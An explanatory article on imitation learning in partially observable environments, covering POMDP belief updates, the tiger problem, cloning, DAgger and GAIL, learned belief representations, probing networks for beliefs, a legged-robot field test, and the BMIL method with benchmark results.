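# Imitation learning under partial observability: belief representations and safer policies

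## What is a belief state, and what does an imitator copy?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from an expert's behaviour, without a hand-written reward to maximise. The expert can be a person with a joystick, a planning program or another trained network. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps the agent's input to an action or to probabilities over actions. Imitation learning is usually chosen because expert demonstrations exist, rewards are hard to design, or trial and error would be unsafe (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Some of the earliest well-known systems steered cars from camera images.

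An agent works under partial observability when its sensors reveal only part of the situation. For example, a single camera frame doesn't show how fast a car is going or who is standing behind a parked van. The latent state is the full condition of the environment, including what the sensors miss. Introductory accounts of imitation tend to leave this complication out. Santana, for example, omits it and remarks that every algorithm in the book still runs on observations in place of states, though performance may suffer. How much it suffers depends a good deal on what the agent does with the information it has already gathered.

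### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, operations researchers developed the theory, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to planning in artificial intelligence. The paper's opening example is a robot in a large office building that sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of some floor but unable to tell whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

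A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the set of latent states
- A, the set of actions
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s
- R, the reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward R(s, a)
- Ω, the set of observations
- O, the observation function, which gives the probability P(o | s′) of observing o on arrival in s′ (in some versions, including that of Kaelbling and colleagues, it depends on the action too)

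The first four parts alone define an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

Once the state is out of sight, a policy that reacts only to the latest observation has to treat every place that looks the same in the same way. The remedy is memory. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The belief state b is the probability distribution over latent states given that history, so b(s) is the probability that the environment is now in state s. The agent does not have to go back over the whole history at each step, because Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one. After action a and observation o,

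b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives a prediction by moving the old probabilities forward through the transition function. The factor in front of it corrects that prediction by giving more weight to states that make the actual observation likely. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A four-cell corridor, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, illustrates the prediction and correction steps. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step puts a third of the probability on the goal cell. The correction step removes that third and rescales the rest, which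 leaves 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though all the cells it has seen look the same.

### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP comes from the same paper. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open either door or listen. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time. The agent gets +10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 each time it listens. After it opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is placed behind a random door.

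Suppose the belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 0.50 and the first growl comes from the left. The update weighs 0.50 × 0.85 against 0.50 × 0.15, which raises the belief to 0.85. After a second growl from the left, the update weighs 0.85 × 0.85 against 0.15 × 0.15, and the belief rises to 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two growls cancel out and the belief returns to 0.50.

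| Growls heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). This exceeds the −1 reward for listening again only when p is above 0.90, the threshold Kaelbling and colleagues report for an agent with one decision left. For an agent that goes on indefinitely, the optimal rule is to keep listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If the accuracy of listening falls from 85% to 65%, the required difference rises to five.

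A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information, such as listening, since almost any action both changes the world and reveals something about it. The optimal policy includes listening because a better belief raises the expected reward from the later choice of door by more than the penalty for listening.

The tiger problem also shows why the belief can replace the history. The sequences left, left and left, right, left, left both end at a belief of 0.97, and the agent should open the right-hand door after either one. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further fact about the past would change the probabilities of the current state. Future rewards and observations depend on the past only through that state and the agent's later actions, and the update needs only the old belief, the action and the new observation. A POMDP is therefore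 equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs and in which the reward for an action is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues note that an optimal policy for this "belief MDP", together with a correct belief update, is optimal for the original problem.

An agent that acts on anything less than the full distribution can fail badly. For example, if the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.55, an agent that treats this best guess as certain and opens the right door has an expected loss of 39.5.

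However, the exact update that gives the correct belief requires the transition and observation functions, which an agent that learns from data does not have, and it takes too much computation in high-dimensional problems, as Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*. In practice, a neural network compresses the history into a vector, called a belief representation, which is used in place of the distribution.

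### Three ways to imitate

An agent with a model and a reward could work out its policy from its beliefs. An imitator usually has neither, so it learns from demonstrations, which record an expert's action at each step and some of what could be observed at the time.

Behaviour cloning treats these recordings as a supervised-learning problem. Training adjusts the policy until it gives the expert's actions high probability on the recorded inputs. For discrete actions, the loss on each pair of state s and expert action a is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π assigns to a in s. For continuous actions, it is typically the squared distance between the expert's action and the policy's. Training requires no further access to the expert and no interaction with the environment. The method's weakness is that the recordings cover only situations that the expert brought about.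 One small error can take the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where the next error is more likely. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the learner encounters when it acts is called distribution shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier bound, under which a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can incur an extra cost of up to T²ε over an episode of T steps. With 100 steps, an error probability of one in a thousand and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound is 10.

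Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to address this problem. It starts with a cloned policy. The learner then acts in the environment, and the expert labels each state it visits with the correct action. These labelled states are added to the dataset, a new policy is trained on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. The learner is therefore trained on the situations that its own errors create. The extra cost now grows as uTε, where ε is the error of the best available policy on the collected states and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the example above yields 0.1 instead of 10. The factor u matters for safety. It stays small when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, but if a wrong action can't be undone, u can grow with T, and the guarantee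 is then no better than the one for cloning. DAgger also needs an expert to be available throughout training, and it lets a half-trained learner act in the environment. To limit that danger, the expert can make a randomly chosen share of the decisions in early rounds, with that share shrinking as training goes on.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns from recordings of an expert, without a reward signal or further access to the expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) train the learner to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is roughly how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Two networks, a policy and a discriminator, train in alternation. The discriminator receives state–action pairs from the learner and the expert, and learns to estimate the probability D that a pair came from the expert. The learner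 then acts in the environment and receives −ln(1 − D) as its reward, which is high when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Reinforcement learning (trial-and-error improvement on a reward) uses this reward to adjust the policy. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels; Santana describes the convention used here as usual in modern code.) Like DAgger, GAIL is on-policy imitation, since the learner trains in situations that it brings about itself. GAIL needs less of the expert's time but a great deal of practice in the environment, which carries its own risks on a physical machine.

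All three methods copy a relation between inputs and actions, so the learner can copy how the expert acts on its belief only if the learner's input contains enough information to determine that belief. Suppose an expert follows the optimal rule in the tiger problem, each episode ends when a door opens, and a learner clones the expert from the latest growl alone. In the recordings, after a growl on the left, the expert opens the right-hand door about 37% of the time and listens again the other 63%. A perfect clone reproduces those frequencies but ignores earlier growls, so it meets the tiger in 15% of episodes, against 3% for the expert, and its average reward is about −9.2 per episode, against the expert's +4.0. A discriminator given only the latest growl and the action could not separate the two, because over many episodes both produce the same growl-action pairs equally often. Cloning works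 if the learner is given the running difference between left and right growls, which determines the belief in this problem.

### Who sees what

In the simplest setting, the learner and the expert have the same observations, and neither sees the latent state. Gangwani and colleagues study this case, with demonstrations that contain only observations and actions. The learner could in principle infer anything the expert could, so the difficulty is building a good enough summary of the history. The clone in the tiger example fails because it ignores that history.

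The expert often sees more than the imitator. Engineers who build a simulator for a robot have access to the latent state, so they can train a policy on it directly and then use cloning or DAgger to transfer that policy to one that runs on camera images. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, call this privileged expert distillation and point to its successes in autonomous driving and robotics. The method is appealing because it separates learning to act from learning to see. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) cites recent versions of it for humanoid robots and for grasping from imperfect visual detections.

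Song and colleagues also describe the best-documented failure of such experts, which is that their behaviour gives the learner no reason to gather information. An expert who could see through the doors in the tiger problem would open the right one at once, so its recordings would contain no listening to copy. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a grid example. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and can walk to the goal without turning, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to find the obstacles. When two states look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, no policy based on the student's current observation can match the teacher. The resulting loss of performance is called the imitation gap.

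The expert and the learner may also see different things, with neither view containing the other. *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which the doctor demonstrates using CT and MRI scans, but the learner must eventually decide using cheaper devices that the doctor never used. During training, the learner can consult the expensive scans on a limited budget. The formal set-up assumes that each kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with the latent state, so every expert policy has an exact counterpart for the learner, and the task is to translate between them. This is a strong assumption for the medical example, because a cheaper device is likely to miss some of what an MRI scan shows. When it does, the learner lacks information as well as having to work with a different kind of observation.

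*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes information that only the expert observes from noise that the expert does not use but that affects both the recorded states and the recorded actions. A learner has good reason to infer the expert's information, but no reason to reproduce the noise.

### What "safer" can mean

One imitator can be safer than another in five concrete ways:

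1. It causes fewer harmful events, such as collisions or opened tiger doors.
2. It recovers from its own mistakes, as when a car that has drifted towards the verge steers back into its lane.
3. It gathers information before an irreversible act. In the tiger problem, it listens first.
4. Its expressed uncertainty matches its real uncertainty, so that of all the occasions on which it reports 97% confidence, it is right on about 97 in 100.
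5. It holds back or asks when information is missing. It leaves both doors shut, or calls someone who knows.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. An agent that reports its uncertainty perfectly may still open a door when it is 85% sure the tiger is not behind it, if the payoffs favour the gamble. An agent that listens forever avoids the tiger but never collects the reward.

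Many studies of imitation measure none of the five directly. They report task return (the sum of rewards) or a success rate, and return weights harm only by the penalty the designer assigned to it. If the penalty were 2 for listening and only 10 for meeting the tiger, an agent that opened a door after a single growl would average 5.0 per episode and the more patient expert 4.0, although the hasty agent would meet the tiger five times as often. Success rates can also fail to separate harm from slowness. In the grid task of Mammadov and colleagues, an episode counts as a failure whether the student hits an obstacle or has simply not reached the goal after 80 steps.

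## How does an agent learn a belief state from incomplete observations?

In the tiger problem, the agent can update its belief with one multiplication and a rescaling, because it has only two latent states to consider and knows how accurate its hearing is. Agents that learn from data rarely have either advantage. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems* that an agent cannot compute its belief without a known model.

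The number of states is the other obstacle. A belief over discrete states has one dimension fewer than the number of states (*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, 2025). Twenty boxes that may each be full or empty have about a million possible states, and one update can involve a trillion pairs of old and new states. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, the sum in the update becomes an integral, and Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst call this computation generally intractable in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022).

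An agent with a perfect belief state must still choose actions. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that solving a belief MDP exactly is PSPACE-hard (thought to need exponential time) when the number of steps is finite, and undecidable when it is infinite. An imitator avoids much of this planning because the expert has already done it, but it still needs a substitute for the belief state.

### What a summary has to preserve

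Subramanian and colleagues call a summary of the history an information state if, for every possible action, it predicts both the expected reward and the next value of the summary as well as the full history does. The second requirement is hard to check directly, but it holds if the agent can compute the new summary from the old one, the action and the new observation, and if the summary predicts the next observation as well as the full history does.

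In the tiger problem, the running difference between left and right growls passes this test, but the latest growl alone does not. Suppose the latest growl came from the left. The probability that the next one also comes from the left is 0.83 if the growl before the latest was on the left too, 0.75 if there was no earlier growl, and 0.50 if the earlier growl was on the right. An agent that records only "left" has to predict the same probability in all three cases.

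A summary of the agent's history has to predict only the reward and its own next value. The belief state always does this, but a much smaller summary sometimes does too. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, a machine wears out in stages that the operator can't see without paying for an inspection. It is enough to record the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then, which the operator can do without knowing how fast the machine wears. A summary can also leave out details that have no bearing on the reward, such as a flickering screen.

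Learned summaries satisfy these conditions approximately, and Subramanian and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward at any step, and δ the largest distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next summary. Over T steps, the best policy according to the learned summary falls short of the best history-based policy by at most 2α, where

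α = Tε + (T − 1)ρδ

and ρ reflects how much the expected future reward varies from one summary to another. If δ is the total of the absolute differences in probability, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest expected future reward. With 100 steps, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and a gap of 20, the loss is at most about 4.

The guarantee holds only if the errors stay below ε and δ on every possible history. A low average error on training data does not show that they do, and the rare histories missing from that data may include the dangerous ones. The bound also applies only to lost reward and does not limit harm.

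### Training on the task alone

The simplest approach is to give the policy a memory and train it only on the task. A recurrent neural network keeps a vector h, its hidden state, and updates it at each step from the old h, the last action and the new observation. A Bayesian update uses the same inputs, with the old belief in place of the old h. A cloned policy keeps its usual loss, −ln π(a | h), with h as the input. In recurrent Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, the network predicts the return from each action. The target for that prediction is the reward received plus the discounted best prediction at the next step, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the target.

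Neither loss includes a term for the latent state, so the network retains information about the past only if it helps with the task and the network learns this during training. Subramanian and colleagues note that such networks do well on benchmarks but have no approximation guarantees.

*Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a game called Sphinx to show how an agent can fail to learn to seek useful information. One of three boxes contains a reward of 1, and opening any box ends the episode. The agent can ask a sphinx which box is right, which lowers its reward by 0.2 and shows the answer for a single step. Asking, remembering the answer and opening that box earns 0.8, while guessing earns 0.33 on average. Asking only lowers the agent's reward until it learns to use the answer, so reinforcement learning often trains it to stop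 asking before then.

An additional loss can train the memory more directly. Gangwani and colleagues use an imitation loss, but most methods have the network predict something about the world.

### Predicting future observations

A predictive state representation describes the agent's situation entirely through probabilities of things it could observe, such as the probability of hearing left both times if it listens twice. The agent can learn these probabilities from its own record of actions and observations, without access to latent states. A neural version minimises −ln p(future observations | summary, future actions). Without conditioning on future actions, the prediction would mix up how the environment responds with what the agent tends to do.

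Contrastive prediction avoids the heavy computation needed to predict whole camera images. The network receives the summary, the future actions and several candidate observations, one of which actually followed while the rest come from other moments. It assigns each candidate a score f, and the loss is −ln(exp f(real) / Σ exp f(candidate)). The network learns whatever distinguishes the real observation from the others, so it learns nothing from details that all the candidates share.

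Prediction losses can also be nearly insensitive to differences that matter for safety. After two growls on the left, the tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 3%, and after three growls with probability 0.5%. The third growl reduces the risk of opening that door more than fivefold, but it raises the probability that the next growl comes from the left only from 0.83 to 0.85. A network could therefore fail to distinguish the two situations with very little increase in training loss.

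Learning a belief state is also harder when an observation only becomes useful later. Wang and colleagues point out that the sphinx's answer helps predict the reward for opening a box several steps later, but not the immediate rewards or observations.

Observations cannot reveal every difference between latent states. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two POMDPs that have different dynamics but produce the same distribution of future observations under every sequence of actions. Learning to predict observations does not train a network to distinguish two states that always produce the same observations, even if only one of them is harmful, for example to someone outside the sensors' range. The paper also notes that the transition and observation probabilities cannot be read directly from a predictive state representation, which makes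 it harder for an engineer to check what the agent considers likely.

### Models that carry a distribution

A particle filter represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, called particles. At each step, the filter moves every particle according to the transition function, weights it by the probability of the actual observation, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. If the model is known, the filter needs no training. Wang and colleagues describe particle filtering as typically limited to small state spaces and known dynamics. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) addresses unknown dynamics. The belief then depends on an estimated model as well as the history, so an error in the model causes errors in every later belief.

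Particle filters can also lose rare possibilities. If a hazard has a probability of one in a thousand, a set of 1,000 independent particles has a 37% chance of omitting it. A policy that acts on those particles has no information that the hazard exists.

Recurrent state-space models learn their own latent variables instead of using given ones. From its memory, the network produces one distribution over the latent variable z before it receives the new observation and another afterwards. The loss has two parts:

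−ln p(o | z, memory) + KL(after ‖ before)

The first part is small when z accounts for the observation o. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is small when the earlier distribution is close to the later one. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses a similar latent summary for imitation from images, on the grounds that an explicit distribution over states is difficult to learn and maintain.

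These models have trouble remembering information over long periods. Wang and colleagues trained one to predict future observations and rewards, and in Sphinx it did no better than choosing a box at random. The form of the distribution also matters, because a single bell curve cannot represent the belief that a pedestrian is on either the left or the right pavement but certainly not in the road between them.

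### Learning from the true state

Engineers can also use a simulator's latent state as a training target for the belief itself. Wang and colleagues built a method called Believer on this idea. It has three stages:

1. An encoder compresses the true state into a few features. Its loss adds up the squared errors in predicting the reward and the next features, plus a penalty on the amount of information the features carry. The penalty pushes out anything the current observation already shows.
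2. A second network learns the distribution of those features given the history. It is a variational autoencoder, which turns random noise z into samples, and its loss is −ln p(features | history, z) plus a KL term that keeps z close to a standard bell curve.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the current observation and a set of samples from that distribution.

The sphinx's answer is now useful immediately because it improves the prediction of the state. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for asking. With no penalty, every method they tested learned to ask. With a penalty of 0.3, only Believer did, although asking was still worth 0.7, compared with 0.33 for guessing. This is direct evidence of an agent gathering information before an irreversible act. The samples that Wang and colleagues plotted formed one cluster if the agent had asked and three clusters, one per box, if it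 had not. They did not report whether the spread of the samples matched the true probabilities in games with noisier information.

Access to the true state was not enough. A version that predicted the raw image of the state failed at Sphinx, because a network can reproduce almost every pixel without identifying the right box. The compact features, however, leave out anything that does not help predict the reward. A state predictor can also make errors on histories unlike those in its training data, including histories the learner produces, and Wang and colleagues kept training theirs on the policy's own experience. All five of their test environments were simulated, and the main measure was return.

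### A robot that falls back on touch

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known field test of a learned belief, which took place on a Swiss mountain. The researchers wanted the four-legged robot ANYmal to see the terrain ahead so it could walk quickly, without depending on what it saw. Depth sensors register tall grass as solid ground and often fail on snow or shiny floors. Earlier outdoor controllers sensed the ground by touch instead of vision, which was reliable but slow.

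Miki and colleagues first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a privileged expert, which received exact terrain heights, friction, contact forces and the random shoves that the simulator applied. They then trained a learner that received only joint and body measurements and 208 noisy height readings from around the feet. In 60% of training episodes the noise was ordinary, in 30% the whole map was badly offset, and in 10% the readings were too noisy to use.

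The learner's belief encoder combines the two senses. A recurrent network turns the body measurements, the visual features l and its own memory into an intermediate belief b′. From b′ it computes a gate α, a number between 0 and 1 for each visual feature, and the final belief is

b = g(b′) + α ⊙ l

where g is a small network and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When α is near 0, vision has no direct path into the belief and the robot relies on touch and memory. The loss is the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's actions, plus half the squared error in reconstructing the true terrain and the other privileged information from b. The learner's own actions generated the training data, as in DAgger.

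The robot walked a 2.2 km loop on the Etzel, with 120 m of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. It reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with 35 on the official signpost, and finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking guide. It did not fall, and people intervened only to refit a shoe and change batteries. Four robots with the same controller later covered more than 1,700 m underground in a robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also without falling. This is direct evidence about safety because falls are harmful.

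Miki and colleagues showed the belief changing by training a decoder that turns b back into a terrain profile. When the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid, the decoded height dropped and stayed low after the foot lifted. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard but kept its balance.

It is less certain how much of this is due to the belief encoder. The main physical comparison was with an older controller that had no vision, and it shows the value of looking ahead. The new controller reliably climbed 30.5 cm steps, while the older one began to fail at 20 cm. The comparison that isolates the encoder took place in simulation. The gate brought the learner's actions closer to the expert's on all ten types of terrain when noise was mild, but made little difference when it was heavy. A version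 without recurrent memory could not reconstruct the privileged information.

The robot also had no explicit measure of its uncertainty. Its sensors can't see the ground beyond a cliff edge, and Miki and colleagues warn that the policy treats the surface as continuous there, so the robot may step off. The reconstruction loss does not solve this problem, because predicting the average of the possible heights minimises squared error. If the hidden ground is level half the time and a metre lower otherwise, the best prediction under that loss is half a metre lower, which is never correct. Miki and colleagues suggest that a robot with an explicit measure of uncertainty could probe doubtful ground with a foot.

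By 2026 the humanoid and grasping robots mentioned earlier used the same pairing of privileged expert and restricted learner. Other recent work uses the simulator to train uncertainty explicitly. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) has the simulator compute the exact posterior over a hidden target θ,

b(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · Π p(oₛ | θ, actions so far)

where p₀ is the starting belief and the product runs over past observations. The agent writes down which answers it considers still possible, and training rewards it for agreeing with the posterior. A lucky guess that the evidence does not support therefore earns no credit as a belief. The method depends on listing every possible target, and the target stays fixed throughout an episode. Neither condition holds for a mountain path.

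### Do trained networks hold beliefs?

Networks trained only on a task or on prediction may still form something like a belief. Researchers test for this by fitting a probe, a simple model that predicts the correct belief from the trained network's internal activity. They do this in small artificial problems, where they can compute or closely approximate the correct belief.

Lambrechts and colleagues measured how many bits of information a recurrent Q-learning agent's hidden state carried about the belief. In one task, the agent sees a sign at the start of a 50-cell corridor and must turn the right way at the far end. The best agents reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits, and none with fewer than 5 achieved the highest possible return. The belief in this task is certain, so the result demonstrates memory more than the ability to handle uncertainty. The same pattern appeared when the agent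 sometimes moved at random, and in a mountain walk where it sensed only a noisy measurement of its altitude. Across the tasks, the correlation between information and return ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. These correlations don't establish whether better beliefs cause better returns or longer training improves both.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that had no effect on the reward, and the agent's memory retained less information about them as training progressed. This is efficient, but what the agent retains depends on the reward, so an agent that has never been penalised for a hazard has just as little reason to keep track of it.

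In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, represent beliefs in their activations. They trained one to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. The correct beliefs for this process form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear probe recovered that fractal from the network's activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. In a second process, many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, and the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) better than distances between next-symbol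 predictions (R² = 0.31).

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations to perform Bayesian updates. Later work has shown that much can remain uncertain even when a probe scores well.

One possibility is that training had little to do with it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how much the symbols revealed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well, with R² between 0.78 and 0.93. Probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did probes that received only the last four symbols:

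| How much symbols reveal | Probe error, trained network | Probe error, untrained network | Probe error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lot | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| a moderate amount | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| little | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The errors are KL divergences from the correct belief. In these processes, the recent symbols nearly determine the belief, and even a network with random weights retains information about recent symbols. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies a shuffled-label control to full-sized language models, but that control would not reveal this problem, because an untrained network also passes it whenever its activity reflects the input.

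The network may also contain the information without using it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes can read the prior, likelihood and posterior from the middle layers of fine-tuned language models, but concludes that the probes cannot show whether the belief has any causal effect on the predictions. To find out, researchers have to change the represented belief and see whether the output changes to match.

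Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using Shai and colleagues' own network. The ordinary least-squares probe read the belief almost perfectly, but pushing the activations along its directions barely moved the output. A ridge probe, which adds a penalty λ on large weights, read the belief about 40 times less accurately in squared error, yet steered the output with about 110 times less error. The reason lies in the weight that a probe gives to each direction of activity:

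weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. With λ = 0, a direction that hardly varies can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny, meaningless covariance. The network does use a belief-like quantity, then, but the most accurate probe pointed almost at right angles to it. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by how well the probe steered, so a researcher who judges probes by accuracy alone would not have found it. They also intervened just before the output, which tests how the network reads its belief and not how it updates it.

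Linear probes may not suit larger models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.2 about 100 samples from a bell curve and found that its internal estimates of the mean and spread lay on curved surfaces, which linear methods might not describe well.

The causal evidence is also weakest when observations reveal little, which is when an agent would most need a belief. Abdullah X swapped activations between sequences with different inferred states and between sequences with the same inferred state, then compared how much each kind of swap changed the output. The difference was 0.227 when the symbols revealed a lot about the state, 0.072 when they revealed a moderate amount, and 0.002 when they revealed little.

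Finally, a probe result applies to the histories researchers tested it on. Lambrechts and colleagues made their agents act more randomly than usual and found that the hidden states still carried information about the belief, though less of it as the randomness increased. They credit this robustness to training in which the agents explored and had to predict the return of every action, including those they would not choose. A network cloned from an expert's recordings does not explore or predict returns during training.

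## How can imitation itself train the belief representation?

Most of the losses described so far train an agent's memory to predict something about the world. An imitator can also be trained on the expert's behaviour. A summary of the history is good enough for copying if it lets the learner act as the expert did, and engineers can train the network that computes the summary directly on that criterion.

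Gangwani and colleagues used imitation to train the belief representation in a method called belief-module imitation learning (BMIL). BMIL extends the adversarial method GAIL to tasks in which the learner can't see the latent state.

### A belief shared by policy and discriminator

BMIL trains three networks together:

- The belief module is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, and its memory vector serves as the belief b.
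- The policy π(a | b) chooses an action from the belief vector.
- The discriminator D(b, a) receives a belief and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert.

The demonstrations contain observations and actions but no beliefs, so the belief module processes them in the same way as the learner's experience. In each round, the learner acts for a few steps and collects the same reward as in GAIL, −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. The round then updates the policy by reinforcement learning, followed by the discriminator and the belief module.

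Ideally, the learner would visit the same latent states as the expert, but neither network can see those states. Gangwani and colleagues justify matching beliefs instead with a chain of inequalities:

D_JS(ρ_π(s), ρ_E(s)) ≤ D_JS(ρ_π(b), ρ_E(b)) ≤ D_JS(ρ_π(b, a), ρ_E(b, a))

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit each state, belief or belief–action pair. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they match. Training reduces the right-hand side, and the left-hand side can't exceed it.

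The first inequality holds because each belief b comes with a distribution p(s | b) over latent states. If that distribution is the same for the learner and the expert, the same random step converts each one's belief frequencies into state frequencies, and this step cannot increase the difference between learner and expert. The second holds because leaving the actions out of a comparison cannot increase the difference either.

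The argument therefore depends on p(s | b) being the same for both agents. Bayes' rule guarantees this for an exact belief state. For a learned vector, it is guaranteed only if the vector already captures what the history reveals about the state. Training is supposed to achieve this, so the inequality may not hold at the start of training.

### How the imitation signal reaches the memory

The belief module's weights, φ, affect the imitation loss by three routes. Changing φ changes the beliefs computed from the expert's recordings and from the learner's trajectories, which changes the discriminator's output on each. It also changes the policy's input, and so the learner's action and everything that happens afterwards.

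The first two routes require only ordinary differentiation through the discriminator. The third passes through the environment, whose equations the learner doesn't have, so Gangwani and colleagues estimate its effect with a policy gradient, which adjusts φ to make actions followed by high rewards more probable.

Training updates the discriminator's weights to make it more accurate, and updates the weights of the policy and the belief module to make the discriminator less accurate. The belief module can therefore lower the discriminator's accuracy by outputting the same vector for every history, because the expert's and learner's beliefs are then identical and contain no information that distinguishes them. Gangwani and colleagues point out that a constant belief would be an optimal solution if the discriminator received only beliefs.

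Also giving the discriminator the actions makes the shortcut less attractive but does not remove it. With a constant belief, the learner only has to match how often the expert takes each action overall. In the tiger problem, about 73% of the expert's actions are listening, and the rest are split equally between opening the two doors. An agent that picked actions at random in those proportions would match the expert perfectly by this measure, but it would meet the tiger in half of its episodes, compared with 3% for the expert.

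BMIL therefore adds three prediction losses, each with its own small network g:

- Forward: ‖oₜ₊ₖ − g(bₜ, actions from t to t+k−1)‖². The belief and the next k actions must predict a future observation.
- Inverse: ‖oₜ₋ₖ − g(bₜ, actions from t−k to t−1)‖². The belief and the last k actions must recover a past observation.
- Action: ‖(actions from t to t+k−1) − g(bₜ, oₜ₊ₖ)‖². The belief and a future observation must recover the actions in between.

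Each loss uses k = 1 and k = 5 and has a weight of 0.2 relative to the imitation loss. A constant belief would do badly on all three, because it would give g no information about where the agent was at time t. These losses also use old trajectories from a replay buffer, so the belief module gets more training from each step in the environment.

### What BMIL achieved

Gangwani and colleagues tested BMIL on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a body has to balance or move forward. They turned the tasks into POMDPs by deleting the velocity readings. The one-legged Hopper, for example, kept 5 of its 11 readings. Each learner had 50 demonstrations and 10 million practice steps, and the scores are average returns over five random seeds.

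| Task | GAIL | GAIL, stacked frames | GAIL, recurrent policy and discriminator | GAIL, recurrent policy only | BMIL | Expert (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 357 | 562 | 400 | 3188 | 4038 | 4500 |
| Humanoid | 1686 | 1284 | 3829 | 2761 | 4382 | 4800 |
| Half-cheetah | 205 | −948 | −922 | 5011 | 5860 | 6500 |
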